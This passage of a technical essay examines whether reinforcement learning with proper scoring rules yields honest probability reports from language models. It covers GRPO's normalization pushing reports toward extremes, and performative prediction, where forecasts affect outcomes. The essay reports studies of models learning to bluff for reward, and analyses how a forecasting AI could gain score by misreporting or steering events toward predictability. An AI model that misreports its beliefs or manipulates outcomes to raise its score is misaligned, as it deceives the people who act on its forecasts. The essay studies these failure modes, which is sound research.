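If the training algorithm decides what is reported, we should expect the harm that Ye and colleagues saw when they restored GRPO's division by the spread of rewards. The reward was still a strictly proper score, but training does not select the best report directly. The model ends up wherever the adjustments to its parameters cancel out. If the average adjustment points away from the best report, training can spoil honest reports that the model has already learned, even though those reports still have the highest expected reward.

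That division, called standard-deviation normalization, is the clearest example. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that it can by itself turn calibrated reports into extreme ones.

### What the division does to the update

In the earlier example, the event has a true probability of 0.7, and the reports of 0.7 and 0.9 can be treated as a group of two. Under the Brier score, the report of 0.9 scores 0.04 above the group average if the event happens and 0.16 below it if the event does not. On average, training therefore makes the report of 0.9 less likely, as it should.

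GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the two rewards, which is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. The report of 0.9 now gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the other 30%, an average of +0.4, so training makes it more likely. A report of 0.99 would also average +0.4 against 0.7. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026), which mainly concerns rewards that depend on the other samples in a group, notes that with two samples the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. This removes the size of the penalty for overconfidence, and the Brier score was proper because of that size.

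The algebra is longer for larger groups. Below, q(k) is the true probability of outcome k given the question, because the update depends on how often each outcome occurs, not on what the model believes.

Subtracting the group's mean reward preserves the direction of the expected update and shrinks it only slightly, to 15/16 of its size in a group of sixteen. In a group of G reports, each reward has weight 1/G in the mean, so its difference from the mean is (1 − 1/G) times its difference from the average of the other rewards. The model draws the other reports independently, so that average does not depend on the report being judged. Subtracting it shifts the reward for every possible report by the same amount, and because the reports' probabilities must add up to 1, the effects of this shift cancel on average.

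The division is different because the spread depends on the outcome. All the reports in a group face the same outcome. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of the scores that the model's current reports would receive if outcome k occurred. In a large group, the division multiplies the update by about 1/(σₖ + ε) whenever outcome k occurs, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since outcome k occurs with probability q(k), its average influence on training is proportional to

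q(k) / (σₖ + ε).

These quantities, rescaled to add up to 1, form a new set of probabilities. The normalized update has the same direction as an ordinary update would have if outcomes occurred with those probabilities, so a strictly proper score moves the reports toward them instead of toward q. Bereket and Leskovec derived the weights for yes-or-no events, and Ye and colleagues proved the result for any number of outcomes. The new probabilities equal the true ones only if σₖ is the same for every outcome.

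For a yes-or-no event with a true probability of 0.7, suppose the model has already learned to report values close to 0.7. The spread of scores for each outcome is then roughly the spread of the reports multiplied by the steepness of the score at 0.7. For the Brier score the slopes are 0.6 if the event happens and −1.4 if it does not. For the log score they are about 1.43 and −3.33. Both pairs are in the ratio 3 to 7, and any other smooth strictly proper rule gives the same ratio. Under such a rule, a reporter with belief 0.7 has the highest expected score at 0.7, so 0.7 times the first slope plus 0.3 times the second must be zero. The weights are therefore 0.7/0.3 for "yes" and 0.3/0.7 for "no", and the effective target is

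(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.84.

The normalized update does not leave reports at 0.84 either, because there the score for "yes" is flatter and the score for "no" steeper. For reports clustered near any value r, the odds of the effective target are the odds of r multiplied by the true odds, here 7 to 3. The target moves from 0.84 to 0.93, then 0.97, then 0.99. It stops only at 0 and 1, and a true probability above one half drives the reports toward 1. For a narrow cluster of reports, the average push has a constant strength proportional to 2q − 1, where q is the true probability of "yes". The improper linear rule pushes in the same way, so the division has in effect replaced a proper rule with the linear one.

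The constant ε is too small in practice to prevent this. If the reports were so similar that σ was far smaller than ε, the rewards would be divided by nearly the same number whether or not the event happened, and the target would return to 0.7. But Ye and colleagues set ε to 0.000001 when they tested the division. In a group of sixteen with fifteen reports of 0.70 and one of 0.71, the standard deviation of the Brier rewards is about 0.0015 if the event happens, which is more than a thousand times ε. If all sixteen reports are identical, the rewards are too, and the group produces no update.

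Rescaling all rewards by the same factor is harmless, but Ye and colleagues show why a factor that varies with the outcome is more serious. Suppose the Brier score is multiplied by ten whenever the event happens. If the true probability is 0.7, the best report rises to about 0.96. But within any group where the event happened, the differences between rewards and the rewards' standard deviation both become ten times as large, so the normalized update is unchanged apart from the effect of ε. The algorithm therefore makes the same updates for two rewards with different best reports, so it cannot find the best report for both.

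GRPO's users had little reason to notice, because the division is mostly harmless in the work that made the method popular. When an answer is either right or wrong and the model's success rate on a question is p, ordinary updates raise p, while normalized ones raise 2 arcsin √p, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). The normalized version gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, but both quantities are highest when the model solves every question. The two methods do not share an optimum in this way when the model reports probabilities.

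### Extreme reports in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the division in a setting without language. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own true probability of "yes", and used that probability to draw each answer at random. The "model" was a table of adjustable chances of making each of 99 reports, from 0.01 to 0.99, in each category. The table could represent every true probability almost exactly, so any failure had to come from the training. The reward was the log score.

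The experiment compared four algorithms: Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with division by the spread of each group's rewards, GRPO without it, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with the prediction of a separately trained value model. Neither divides by the group's spread. GRPO with the division drove the reports to 0.99 in every category whose true probability was above one half, and to 0.01 in every category below it. The other three algorithms produced well-calibrated reports.

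The second test used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and data from real experiments. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured how the activity of other genes changed. The model read the name of a gene and a list of 15 genes that marked a pattern of activity, and reported the chance, from 1% to 99%, that turning down the named gene would strongly affect the pattern. Bereket and Leskovec tested it on genes not used in training.

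| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Counting any report above 0.5 as "yes", all four algorithms had an accuracy of 75% on the synthetic data and 67% or 68% on the CRISPR data. A researcher who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. The ECE of 0.239 on the synthetic data is close to what the algebra predicts. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every report is 0.01 or 0.99, the average gap is about 0.24.

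The CRISPR figure for GRPO is less representative of what a careful developer would get. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four models at the same late point in training, but GRPO's score on validation data had begun to fall early, so stopping sooner would have given a better model. Their analysis explains the timing. The division causes no distortion when a model's reports are spread evenly over all values, because the scores then vary equally for both outcomes. The distortion appears as the reports gather near the true probability, and it grows as they become more extreme.

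The experiments also ruled out clipping as the cause of the miscalibration. PPO and GRPO usually make several updates from one batch of outputs, and they clip the policy ratio, which limits how much an update can gain by making an output more or less likely than it was when the model wrote it. This makes the update slightly biased. In the synthetic test, with ten updates per batch and either a loose or a very tight limit, ECE stayed at 0.008 or below for every algorithm without the division and at 0.239 for GRPO with it. The CRISPR runs also used clipping. An update can therefore be biased without making the reported probabilities noticeably dishonest, and how a bias affects the different outcomes seems to matter more than whether there is one.

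Ye and colleagues extended the test to forecasting real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air with the Brier score and with the log score, each with and without the division, and kept everything else the same. When the reward was the Brier score, the final Brier loss on Forecast-Dojo was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. When the reward was the log score, the loss was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model had a loss of 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse.

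Unusable output accounts for about half the difference in the pair trained with the Brier score. Of the normalized model's 3,188 forecasts, 121 could not be read as probabilities, compared with 3 for the other model, and each received the worst possible score. In the log-score pair, only 10 and 13 forecasts were unusable, and the difference was just as large. The division also made the scores significantly worse when Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were usable from both models. The share of forecasts whose most likely outcome came true did not differ significantly. The division mainly worsened calibration, and the normalized models were overconfident.

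### When the distortion is not overconfidence

With more than two outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious. Ye and colleagues prove that the division sharpens the target if the more likely outcomes have smaller spreads of scores. Otherwise, the target can be flatter than the true distribution or favor the wrong outcome.

Suppose three candidates have true chances of 40%, 30% and 30% of winning an election. The model's reports are close to these values and differ only in the leader's probability, with the rest split equally between the other two. A small increase in the leader's probability changes the Brier score 1.5 times as much if the leader wins as if a rival wins. The leader's win therefore gets less weight, relative to its probability, than a rival's win, and the effective target is about 31%, 35% and 35%, which puts the most likely winner last. This happens because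 the division again keeps little more than the sign of the change, and raising the leader's probability worsens the score 60% of the time.

Most of the test events in Forecast-Dojo had more than two possible outcomes, and the models still became overconfident, so flattening may be uncommon in practice. The formula also describes only the direction of an update at one moment, for a large group of reports based on the same evidence. In AlphaBet's training, the sixteen forecasts in a group could come from different searches and rely on different articles. The theorem explains why there is a distortion, but researchers have to run experiments to measure its size and direction over a full training run.

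### Noisy outcomes and damaged reasoning

Removing the division restores the average direction of the update, but a single update can still be far from the average. Suppose the true probability is again 0.7 and training compares reports of 0.7 and 0.8. The report of 0.8 gets a Brier score 0.05 higher if the event happens and 0.15 lower if it does not. On average it scores 0.01 lower, but the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.09. The average disadvantage reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 separate outcomes. Distinguishing 0.71 from 0.70 with the same confidence takes about 34,000. Drawing more reports for each question does not help, because they are all scored against the same outcome.

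Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied this problem with American football. At any point in an NFL game, the model reports the probability that the team in possession will win. They found that rewarding each report with its Brier score against the actual result made calibration worse. One of the two causes they identify is the noise in a single result, which pulls the model toward whichever team happened to win.

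The other is damage to the model's written reasoning. A policy gradient reinforces an entire output, including the reasoning that came before the number. If a muddled argument ends in a report of 95% and the team wins, training makes that argument more likely. Singh and colleagues report that the reasoning became incoherent over time. *OpenForecaster*, a post that introduces the forecasting system of that name, raises a similar concern about yes-or-no questions, which faulty reasoning can easily answer correctly. This is one reason the system's developers trained it on open-ended questions.

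Singh and colleagues score the report against an empirical win rate, the share of past games won by teams in a comparable situation, instead of the result of the game. If that rate is right on average, the best report stays the same and most of the noise disappears. They also either have the model report a probability without reasoning or protect the reasoning with a gradient mask, which lets training act on the final forecast but not on the text before it. With the new reward and no written reasoning, a model with 7 billion parameters became as well calibrated as the betting market. With the mask, the model's reasoning still led to its forecast.

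However, the win rate limits what the model can learn. A simple statistical table built from the same information had the same Brier score as the trained model, and so did a much larger language model with no special training. The market was still slightly better, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information about the game. With a reward based on past averages, a model gains nothing by using such information, even if it has it. No table of comparable cases exists for most of the political and economic events that people want forecasts for.

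Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of noise more directly, using an artificial forecasting task with known true probabilities. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. In one condition, Levy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the answer itself. In another, the model trained on a single coin flip weighted by the answer, so that an answer of 40 became "yes" 40% of the time. A third condition rewarded only correct formatting. Levy ran the coin-flip condition twice with different flips. One run ended close to the model trained on the true values, and the other ended close to the model trained only on formatting.

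Levy concluded that randomness in the coin flips matters a great deal, and trained the main forecasting models on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. But Levy's version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of noise from the effect of the division. When the target is a known number, each report can receive only one score, and the division only changes the size of the update. When the target is a coin flip, the division reweights the two outcomes and pushes reports toward the extremes. Training on true probabilities should therefore work better even if noise does no harm. AlphaBet learned from single outcomes without the division and improved considerably, which suggests that noise alone does not necessarily prevent a model from learning.

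Gradient masks may weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) applied one while training models to argue about moral questions. The final answers came to repeat less of the reasoning, even though no gradient acted on the reasoning directly. This may be because the same parameters produce both, so training one also changes the other. The result does not contradict the finding of Singh and colleagues, because repeated wording is a poor measure of whether an answer depends on the reasoning, and moral argument is very different from football. But it shows that a mask cannot guarantee a link between the forecast and the argument before it. Bereket and Leskovec similarly warn that the written reasoning of their well-calibrated models did not necessarily treat uncertainty rigorously.

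### Scoring probabilities directly

Some of the noise comes from the outcome, and some comes from the algorithm sampling reports at random. Direct scoring, as in ConfTuner, avoids this sampling by calculating the update from the model's probabilities.

Sampling and direct scoring can have the same average update. Suppose a model assigns probability pₐ to each option a, picks one option at random according to those probabilities, and receives cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is not. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, give a short proof that a policy gradient with this reward follows the Brier score. Each option's contribution to the average update is the chance of picking it, times its reward, times the gradient of ln pₐ. Since pₐ ∇ ln pₐ = ∇pₐ, the sum over all options is

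Σ pₐ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇ ln pₐ = Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)².

The last expression is half the gradient of the Brier score, in the original version that counts every option.

This example also supports the claim about algorithms, but here an improper reward leads to honest reports, whereas with the division a proper reward leads to dishonest ones. For a yes-or-no question where "yes" is right 70% of the time, a model that gives "yes" probability p receives an average reward of (0.7 − p)(2p − 1). The maximum is 0.02, at p = 0.6, and the honest value of 0.7 gives zero. A reporter who understood this reward as a payment would report 0.6. The policy gradient still settles at 0.7, because it treats each reward as a fixed number and ignores its dependence on the model's own probability.

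Sampled updates have the same average as direct ones but are noisier. If p is 0.7 and "yes" is correct, direct scoring moves p by the same amount each time, say 0.6 units. Sampling moves it by about 0.43 units when the model picks "yes", which happens 70% of the time, and by 1 unit when it picks "no". Antunes and colleagues therefore score the probabilities directly whenever they know the right answer. Their models sort documents for a legal office, and the correct label is available because their training data is mostly synthetic.

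They recommend sampling when only the result of the chosen action is known. If the office sends a document to the wrong department, it learns that the choice was wrong but not which department was right. Sampling is also needed when a model has to search for articles or write out its reasoning first, because a choice of words can't be adjusted by a small amount as a number can. Directly scoring AlphaBet's final probabilities could not, on its own, have taught it what to search for. Direct scoring also does not reduce the noise in the outcome, because an event still happens only once.

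Comparisons between the two approaches often change the reward along with the algorithm. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* finds that supervised fine-tuning improves the calibration of a model's decision probabilities, while reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards worsens it. But supervised fine-tuning normally uses the log score, which is proper, and a right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for calibration. Believers in proper rewards would predict this result, so it is little evidence about the effect of sampling.

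### Whether these are repairable faults

Supporters of proper rewards can reply that these are all faults of implementation. The division is one operation in the code, and models trained without it were well calibrated under three different algorithms. With the division, the average update does not point toward higher expected reward, so the algorithm does not do what the theory requires. The remedy for noise is more data or smaller steps. Supporters can therefore still treat the scoring rule as the right guide, since researchers used the theory of proper scores to work out which step to remove.

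The reply is convincing about the division itself, because Bereket and Leskovec reduced ECE by a factor of eight on real data when they removed the division. The reply is weaker as a general claim, because calibration still varied widely among Rewarding Doubt, RLCR and ConfTuner, none of which used the division. Those experiments also differed in their questions and data, so they cannot show how much the algorithm contributed.

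Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Honesty Is a Race*. They used GRPO without the division to train models to give verdicts instead of probabilities. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. If it said that the statement followed, it received a guaranteed reward without having to give a proof, even if the answer was false. Such a false answer was a bluff. If it said that the statement did not follow, it also had to list everything that did, and it received a larger reward if a program accepted the list. At the start, the model's lists were right 66% of the time, and an honest attempt received on average 92% of the reward for a bluff.

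Three models trained on these rewards from the start mostly learned to bluff, and after 160 steps they gave the honest verdict on at most 47% of the false statements. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model first with a reward for valid proofs and lists only, which raised the accuracy of its lists to 77%. An honest attempt was then worth about 7% more than a bluff under the original rewards. When they switched to those rewards, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The final reward and the algorithm were the same in both cases. The model was able to answer more honestly and get a higher reward, but whether it learned to do so depended on where training began.

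On an easier version of the task, they also compared this reward with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The two rewards had the same expected value at first. When an honest attempt was worth 95% of a bluff, all four models trained with the real check recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty, while all four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. This result is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because the expected values stopped being equal as soon as the model's lists improved.

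A stated probability may be easier to learn than a verdict of this kind. Under the Brier score, moving a report a little closer to the true probability always raises the expected reward, so a model never has to pass through lower-scoring reports to reach the honest one. If a model can adjust each report separately, as Bereket and Leskovec's table can, updates that point in the right direction on average should reach the true probability from almost any starting point. A language model uses the same parameters for all its questions, reasoning and searches, so it may not be able to reach the true probabilities through steady increases in reward.

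An extension of Levy's experiment could settle much of this. It would train language models on questions with known true probabilities. It would separately vary whether the reward uses the true probability or a single outcome, whether the algorithm divides by the spread, and whether training acts on the written reasoning. It would also need several starting models and many sets of coin flips, since Levy's two runs differed so much. If every version without the division ended near the true probabilities given enough data, the remaining problems would be the expense of training and the need for careful programming. If the final reports still depended on the starting model or the treatment of the reasoning, a strictly proper reward with a correct average update would not be enough to predict what a model reports.

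## The view that no ordinary score is enough once a report affects the outcome

Both views so far assume that the probability of the event is fixed, and they concern whether training will lead the model to report it. When people act on a forecast and change that probability, even a model that perfectly maximizes its expected score may score better with a false report than with an honest one.

The theory of proper scoring developed around examples in which the report cannot affect the outcome, such as McCarthy's weatherman, who cannot make it rain by forecasting rain. Oka, Todo and colleagues point out in *Predicting Own Action* that any proper rule works for events the forecaster cannot control, like tomorrow's weather. They study workers who predict their own actions. A worker who reports a 100% chance of doing a job tomorrow, and then does it, gets the highest possible score, so the rule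 rewards her for making herself predictable.

Most forecasters have less control over the outcome than that worker and more than the weatherman. Forecasts of inflation affect what consumers buy, and forecasts of crime affect where the police go (Hudson 2024, *Joint Scoring Rules*). Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for such cases in 2020, when they studied machine-learning models whose use changes the data they have to fit. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, and later Oesterheld and colleagues asked what happens to proper scoring rules when forecasts affect outcomes.

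### Fixed points and best reports

Let f(r) be the probability of the event once the reporter has stated r. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the reporter knows f and that the person who pays for the forecast does not. The reporter's belief then depends on r, so it is no longer a single number q.

A report is a fixed point if r = f(r). The reporter can state it and still believe it afterward, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty. A report is performatively optimal if it has the highest expected score when its effect on the outcome counts, that is, if it maximizes

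f(r) · S(r, 1) + (1 − f(r)) · S(r, 0).

When f is constant, the two standards agree under any strictly proper rule. Otherwise they usually differ. Suppose

f(r) = 0.6 + a(r − 0.6),

where a measures the influence of the report. If a is 0.3, raising the report by 10 percentage points raises the probability by 3. For any a below 1, the only fixed point is 0.6.

Writing x for r − 0.6, the expected Brier score works out to

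−0.24 + 0.2ax − (1 − 2a)x².

With a = 0.3, this is highest at x = 0.075. The best report is then 0.675, which raises the event's probability to only 0.6225, so the reporter overstates it. With a = 0.5, the squared term vanishes and the score keeps rising with the report, so the best report is 1, although the event then has a probability of only 0.8. The table adds other strengths of influence and the corresponding figures for the log score.

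| Influence a | Best report, Brier | Resulting probability | Best report, log | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.601 | 0.612 | 0.601 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.666 | 0.620 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.712 |
| 0.8 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.973 | 0.899 |

With a weak influence of 0.1, the report in this example is off by about one percentage point under either rule. Very strong influence also reduces the error under the Brier score, because the outcome follows the report so closely that even a report of 1 is nearly accurate.

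### Why predictable outcomes pay more

An ordinary proper score can reward a reporter for changing the event's probability. The expected score for a report r is G(f(r)) minus the divergence between f(r) and r, where f(r) is the event's probability given that report and G is the convex function that gives the expected score of an honest report. The divergence is the penalty for misreporting. The reporter can change G(f(r)) only if the report affects the outcome. Under the Brier score, G rises toward both ends, so such a reporter has an incentive to push the event's probability toward 0 or 1.

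Near a fixed point, this reward outweighs the penalty if the misreport is small enough. In the example, moving the report by x changes the first part by roughly 0.2ax, while the penalty is (1 − a)²x². When x is small, x² is much smaller, so some dishonest report scores higher than the honest one, however weak the influence is. The exceptions are when the influence is exactly zero or the fixed point is at the bottom of the curve, which is 0.5 for the Brier score.

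Chan proved this for every strictly proper rule when f has the form used above. Oesterheld and colleagues generalized it to other kinds of influence and to any number of outcomes. They showed that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also showed that a fixed point may not be the best report even when it is the only one. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point short of certainty, there is some f that has no other fixed point but under which another report scores higher.

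Chan considered whether audits could restore honesty. An auditor may catch the reporter misreporting and impose a fine. If the expected fine is the squared distance between the report and the honest answer of 0.6, then with a = 0.3 the best report under the Brier score falls from 0.675 to 0.621. A heavier fine brings the best report closer to 0.6, but no finite fine of this kind makes it exactly 0.6, because the fine for misreporting by a small amount x is proportional to x², as is the loss in Brier score. The auditor also has to know the honest answer.

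The bias can also pull reports toward 50%. In another of Chan's models, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when voters stay home because their candidate seems sure to win. Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of winning before any confident forecast appears. In Chan's formula, the only fixed point is about 73%, but the best report under the Brier score is about 68%, which leaves the candidate with a 76% chance. The reporter understates the lead because this keeps voters turning out and makes the result easier to predict.

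### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues derived a condition for the best report that shows what the error depends on. For a yes-or-no event with smooth f and G, and a best report strictly between 0 and 1, it reduces to

r − f(r) = f′(r) · G′(r) / G″(r).

Here f′ is the local strength of the report's influence on the outcome, G′ is the slope of the curve and G″ is its curvature. The slope measures how much the reporter gains from a more predictable event, and the curvature measures how much the reporter loses by misreporting.

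For the Brier score, the right-hand side is a(r − 0.5), so the error is never more than half the influence. An error of that size occurs when the influence is 0.3 and the fixed point is about 0.786, since the best report is then 1 but the event happens only 85% of the time. For the log score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the influence, and the best report is never complete certainty because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

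Small absolute errors can still matter for rare events. Suppose the fixed point is 1% and the influence is 0.5. The best report under the log score is about 0.13%, which gives the event a probability of about 0.57%. The report is off by less than half a percentage point, but someone who relied on it to decide whether to buy insurance would underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

Given this condition, a designer can keep the error small by choosing a curve whose curvature is large compared with its slope everywhere, which is possible for yes-or-no events. If G′(r) = e^(Kr), the ratio of slope to curvature is 1/K at every report, so the error is at most the influence divided by K. With an influence of 0.3 and K = 30, the error is at most 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential rules of this kind to show that the error can be made as small as one likes, provided the designer knows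 an upper limit on the influence.

The drawback is that the expected penalty for a small misreport then varies enormously with the probability. With K = 30, the same misreport lowers the expected reward about 150 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2, and about three million times as much near 3/4 as near 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a reward might predict much worse in the range where the penalty is small. They also proved that under any proper rule that guarantees a small error, the penalty varies by a factor that grows exponentially as the guaranteed error shrinks.

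With three or more outcomes, this remedy fails. The forecasts for three outcomes form a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. A reporter can move its forecast along a contour line, where G is constant, while the influence of that move pushes the true probabilities up the slope. The penalty for such a misreport depends on how steep the bowl is and how sharply the contour bends. A steeper bowl doesn't help, because it raises the penalty and the reward for influence in the same proportion. Only sharper bends would help, but a contour that crosses much of the triangle cannot bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that, for a given strength of influence, every proper rule has some form of influence under which the best report's error exceeds a certain minimum.

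That minimum is small, however. For weak influence, their proof gives an unavoidable error of about 0.013 times the influence. The theorem rules out a perfect scoring rule for three outcomes, but not one that would be good enough for many purposes.

To measure the errors in less carefully chosen cases, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated events with five possible outcomes under the Brier score. In each simulated world, each of the five forecasts that are certain of one outcome led to its own random set of outcome probabilities, and forecasts in between led to the corresponding mixtures of those sets. The program found the best report within a time limit in 948 of 1,000 worlds. On average, that report was 0.100 away from the probabilities it produced, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance was above 0.138.

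These worlds were random, so they provide little evidence about how often real forecasts go wrong. Forecasts in them also had a strong influence on outcomes. On average, a change in the forecast could shift the outcome probabilities by up to about 0.56 times the size of that change. A question on a prediction market that few people follow would be much closer to the first rows of the table above.

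People respond to predictions about themselves, at least when they believe an AI made them. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. One always held $1. The other held $3 if an AI had supposedly predicted that the participant would leave the first box behind, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents were already settled, taking both boxes always paid $1 more. In one experiment with 601 people, 42% to 45% still left the dollar behind when told that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when told that a random device had filled the box.

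In another experiment, 201 people made the same choice five times while the predictions stayed fixed. The share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their behavior. This is partly explained by money, since the prediction determined what was in the box, and people who kept finding it empty had a financial reason to take both. The experiments show that the presence of a predictor can change behavior, but they do not measure the effect of raising or lowering a stated probability.

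### Which training procedures reward influence

Even if a model could get the best score by using its report to influence the outcome, this matters only if training leads the model to do so. The forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes that even the ordinary argument for honesty assumes that the AI has adopted its score as a goal. A model that never learned to treat outcomes as something it could change would have no reason to steer them. Whether it learns this depends on what the training procedure compares.

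In repeated retraining, developers release a model, record the outcomes that follow, fit the next model to those outcomes, and start again. They do not compare the effects of different reports. Under a strictly proper score, the best fit to the recorded outcomes is their frequency, so the report after r is f(r). In the example with a = 0.5, a first report of 1 leads to 0.8, then 0.7, then 0.65, approaching the fixed point of 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues had already studied this procedure and found conditions under which it converges.

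For a yes-or-no event, retraining settles if the report's influence on the true probability always stays below some number smaller than 1. If people react abruptly, it may never settle. Suppose a town reinforces its flood barrier whenever the forecast probability of a flood is above 0.5, which lowers the true probability from 0.8 to 0.2. Successive models will report 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and so on. No report equals the true probability that results from it, so there is no fixed point and no honest forecast of this kind. A fixed point is certain to exist if f, which gives the true probability that results from each report, is continuous and so has no such jumps.

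Developers can also adjust the model after every outcome. One way is to take the outcome as given and calculate how the score would have changed if the report had been slightly different. For a yes-or-no event, the average step is then proportional to

G″(r) · (f(r) − r),

which is zero only at a fixed point. The true slope of the expected score has a second term, f′(r) · G′(r), which is the reward for influence. This calculation leaves it out. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such steps converge to a nearby fixed point if the steps are small and the influence there is weak enough. Direct scoring, as in ConfTuner, also holds the outcome fixed, so it too should lead toward fixed points if training uses live events.

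A policy gradient compares the scores that different reports received. Suppose that a = 0.5 and that a model reports 0.6 on half of many similar live events and 1 on the other half. The reports of 0.6 average −0.24 under the Brier score. The reports of 1 average −0.20, because they raise the event's probability to 0.8, so training makes the report of 1 more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a policy gradient on the full expected score leads toward performatively optimal reports, as does a method that learns to estimate the score of each possible report and then picks the report with the highest estimate. Sampling and direct scoring can have the same average update when the outcome is independent of the report, but their average updates differ when the outcome depends on it.

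The baseline also affects which report training favors. Suppose GRPO compares two draft reports on the same event, 0.6 and 1. The developer publishes one at random, and the program scores both against what happens. The event's probability is 0.6 or 0.8, depending on which draft the public saw, and 0.7 on average. The expected Brier score is then −0.22 for the draft of 0.6 and −0.30 for the draft of 1, so training favors 0.6. Both drafts benefit equally from the published draft's effect on the outcome, so subtracting the group's average cancels that benefit.

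This protection depends on the drafts sharing one outcome. It disappears if the model makes only one report per event and the baseline comes from other events, or if each draft goes to different readers and has its own outcome. Training would also reward influence if a simulator worked out the consequences of each draft separately. Two developers could therefore both train with the Brier score and a policy gradient on live events, but give their models opposite incentives.

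Noise also provides some protection, but only when the report has a weak influence on the outcome. With a = 0.3, the best report scores 0.00225 higher on average than the honest one. Under the Brier score, each of the two reports would have to be tried on about 30,000 separate events before that difference reached twice its standard error. With a = 0.5, the difference is 0.04, and about 420 events for each report would be enough.

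Even if a training method ignores influence, a developer may bring the incentive back by choosing among models. Suppose a company trains several versions of a model, publishes their forecasts, and keeps the version with the highest total score. A version that makes events more predictable has an advantage, even if no training step rewarded it for that. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described hidden incentives of this kind in 2020. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an automated search for the best learning algorithm. If the search ranked algorithms by accumulated score, it would favor those that exploit their influence.

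Hudson, who proposes removing the incentive through zero-sum competition between reporters, lists four ways it could arise without any gradient through the outcome. Selection by a developer could produce it, and economic competition between forecasting companies could work in the same way. The model could also search internally, comparing candidate reports by their expected scores. Finally, developers may one day build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

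The remaining route is generalization, the one most relevant to current forecasting models. On events that are already over, like those in AlphaBet's training, a model that reports what it believes and a model that looks for the highest-scoring report will give the same report and earn the same reward. The training data cannot distinguish them, but they would act differently once the public began to rely on their forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues consider the more hopeful case, in which a model trained on historical data never learns to take its own effects into account. It would adjust its report until the report matched what it expected to happen after making it, and would end at a fixed point if it settled at all. The scoring rule does not guarantee either kind of generalization.

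### When several honest reports are possible

A model that always reports fixed points can still do harm, because an event may have more than one. Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for their bank-run example:

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper reports a 10% chance of a run, most readers leave their money in the bank and the chance is 10%. If it reports 90%, enough of them withdraw their money to make the chance 90%. Both reports are honest and have an expected Brier score of −0.09, but their consequences for the bank and its customers are very different.

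A report of 1 has the highest expected Brier score, −0.054, even though it is not a fixed point, since it makes the probability of a run about 0.95. An exponential rule would bring the reporter close to a fixed point, but it would also make the reporter prefer some fixed points to others. With G′(r) = e^(Kr), the curve rises from 0 to 1, so the reporter scores higher as the run becomes more likely, and among the fixed points it would prefer 0.9. With the mirror image of that curve, it would prefer 0.1. A designer who knew in advance which outcome was harmless could use this, but it would mean putting a preference about the world into a rule that was supposed to reward only accuracy.

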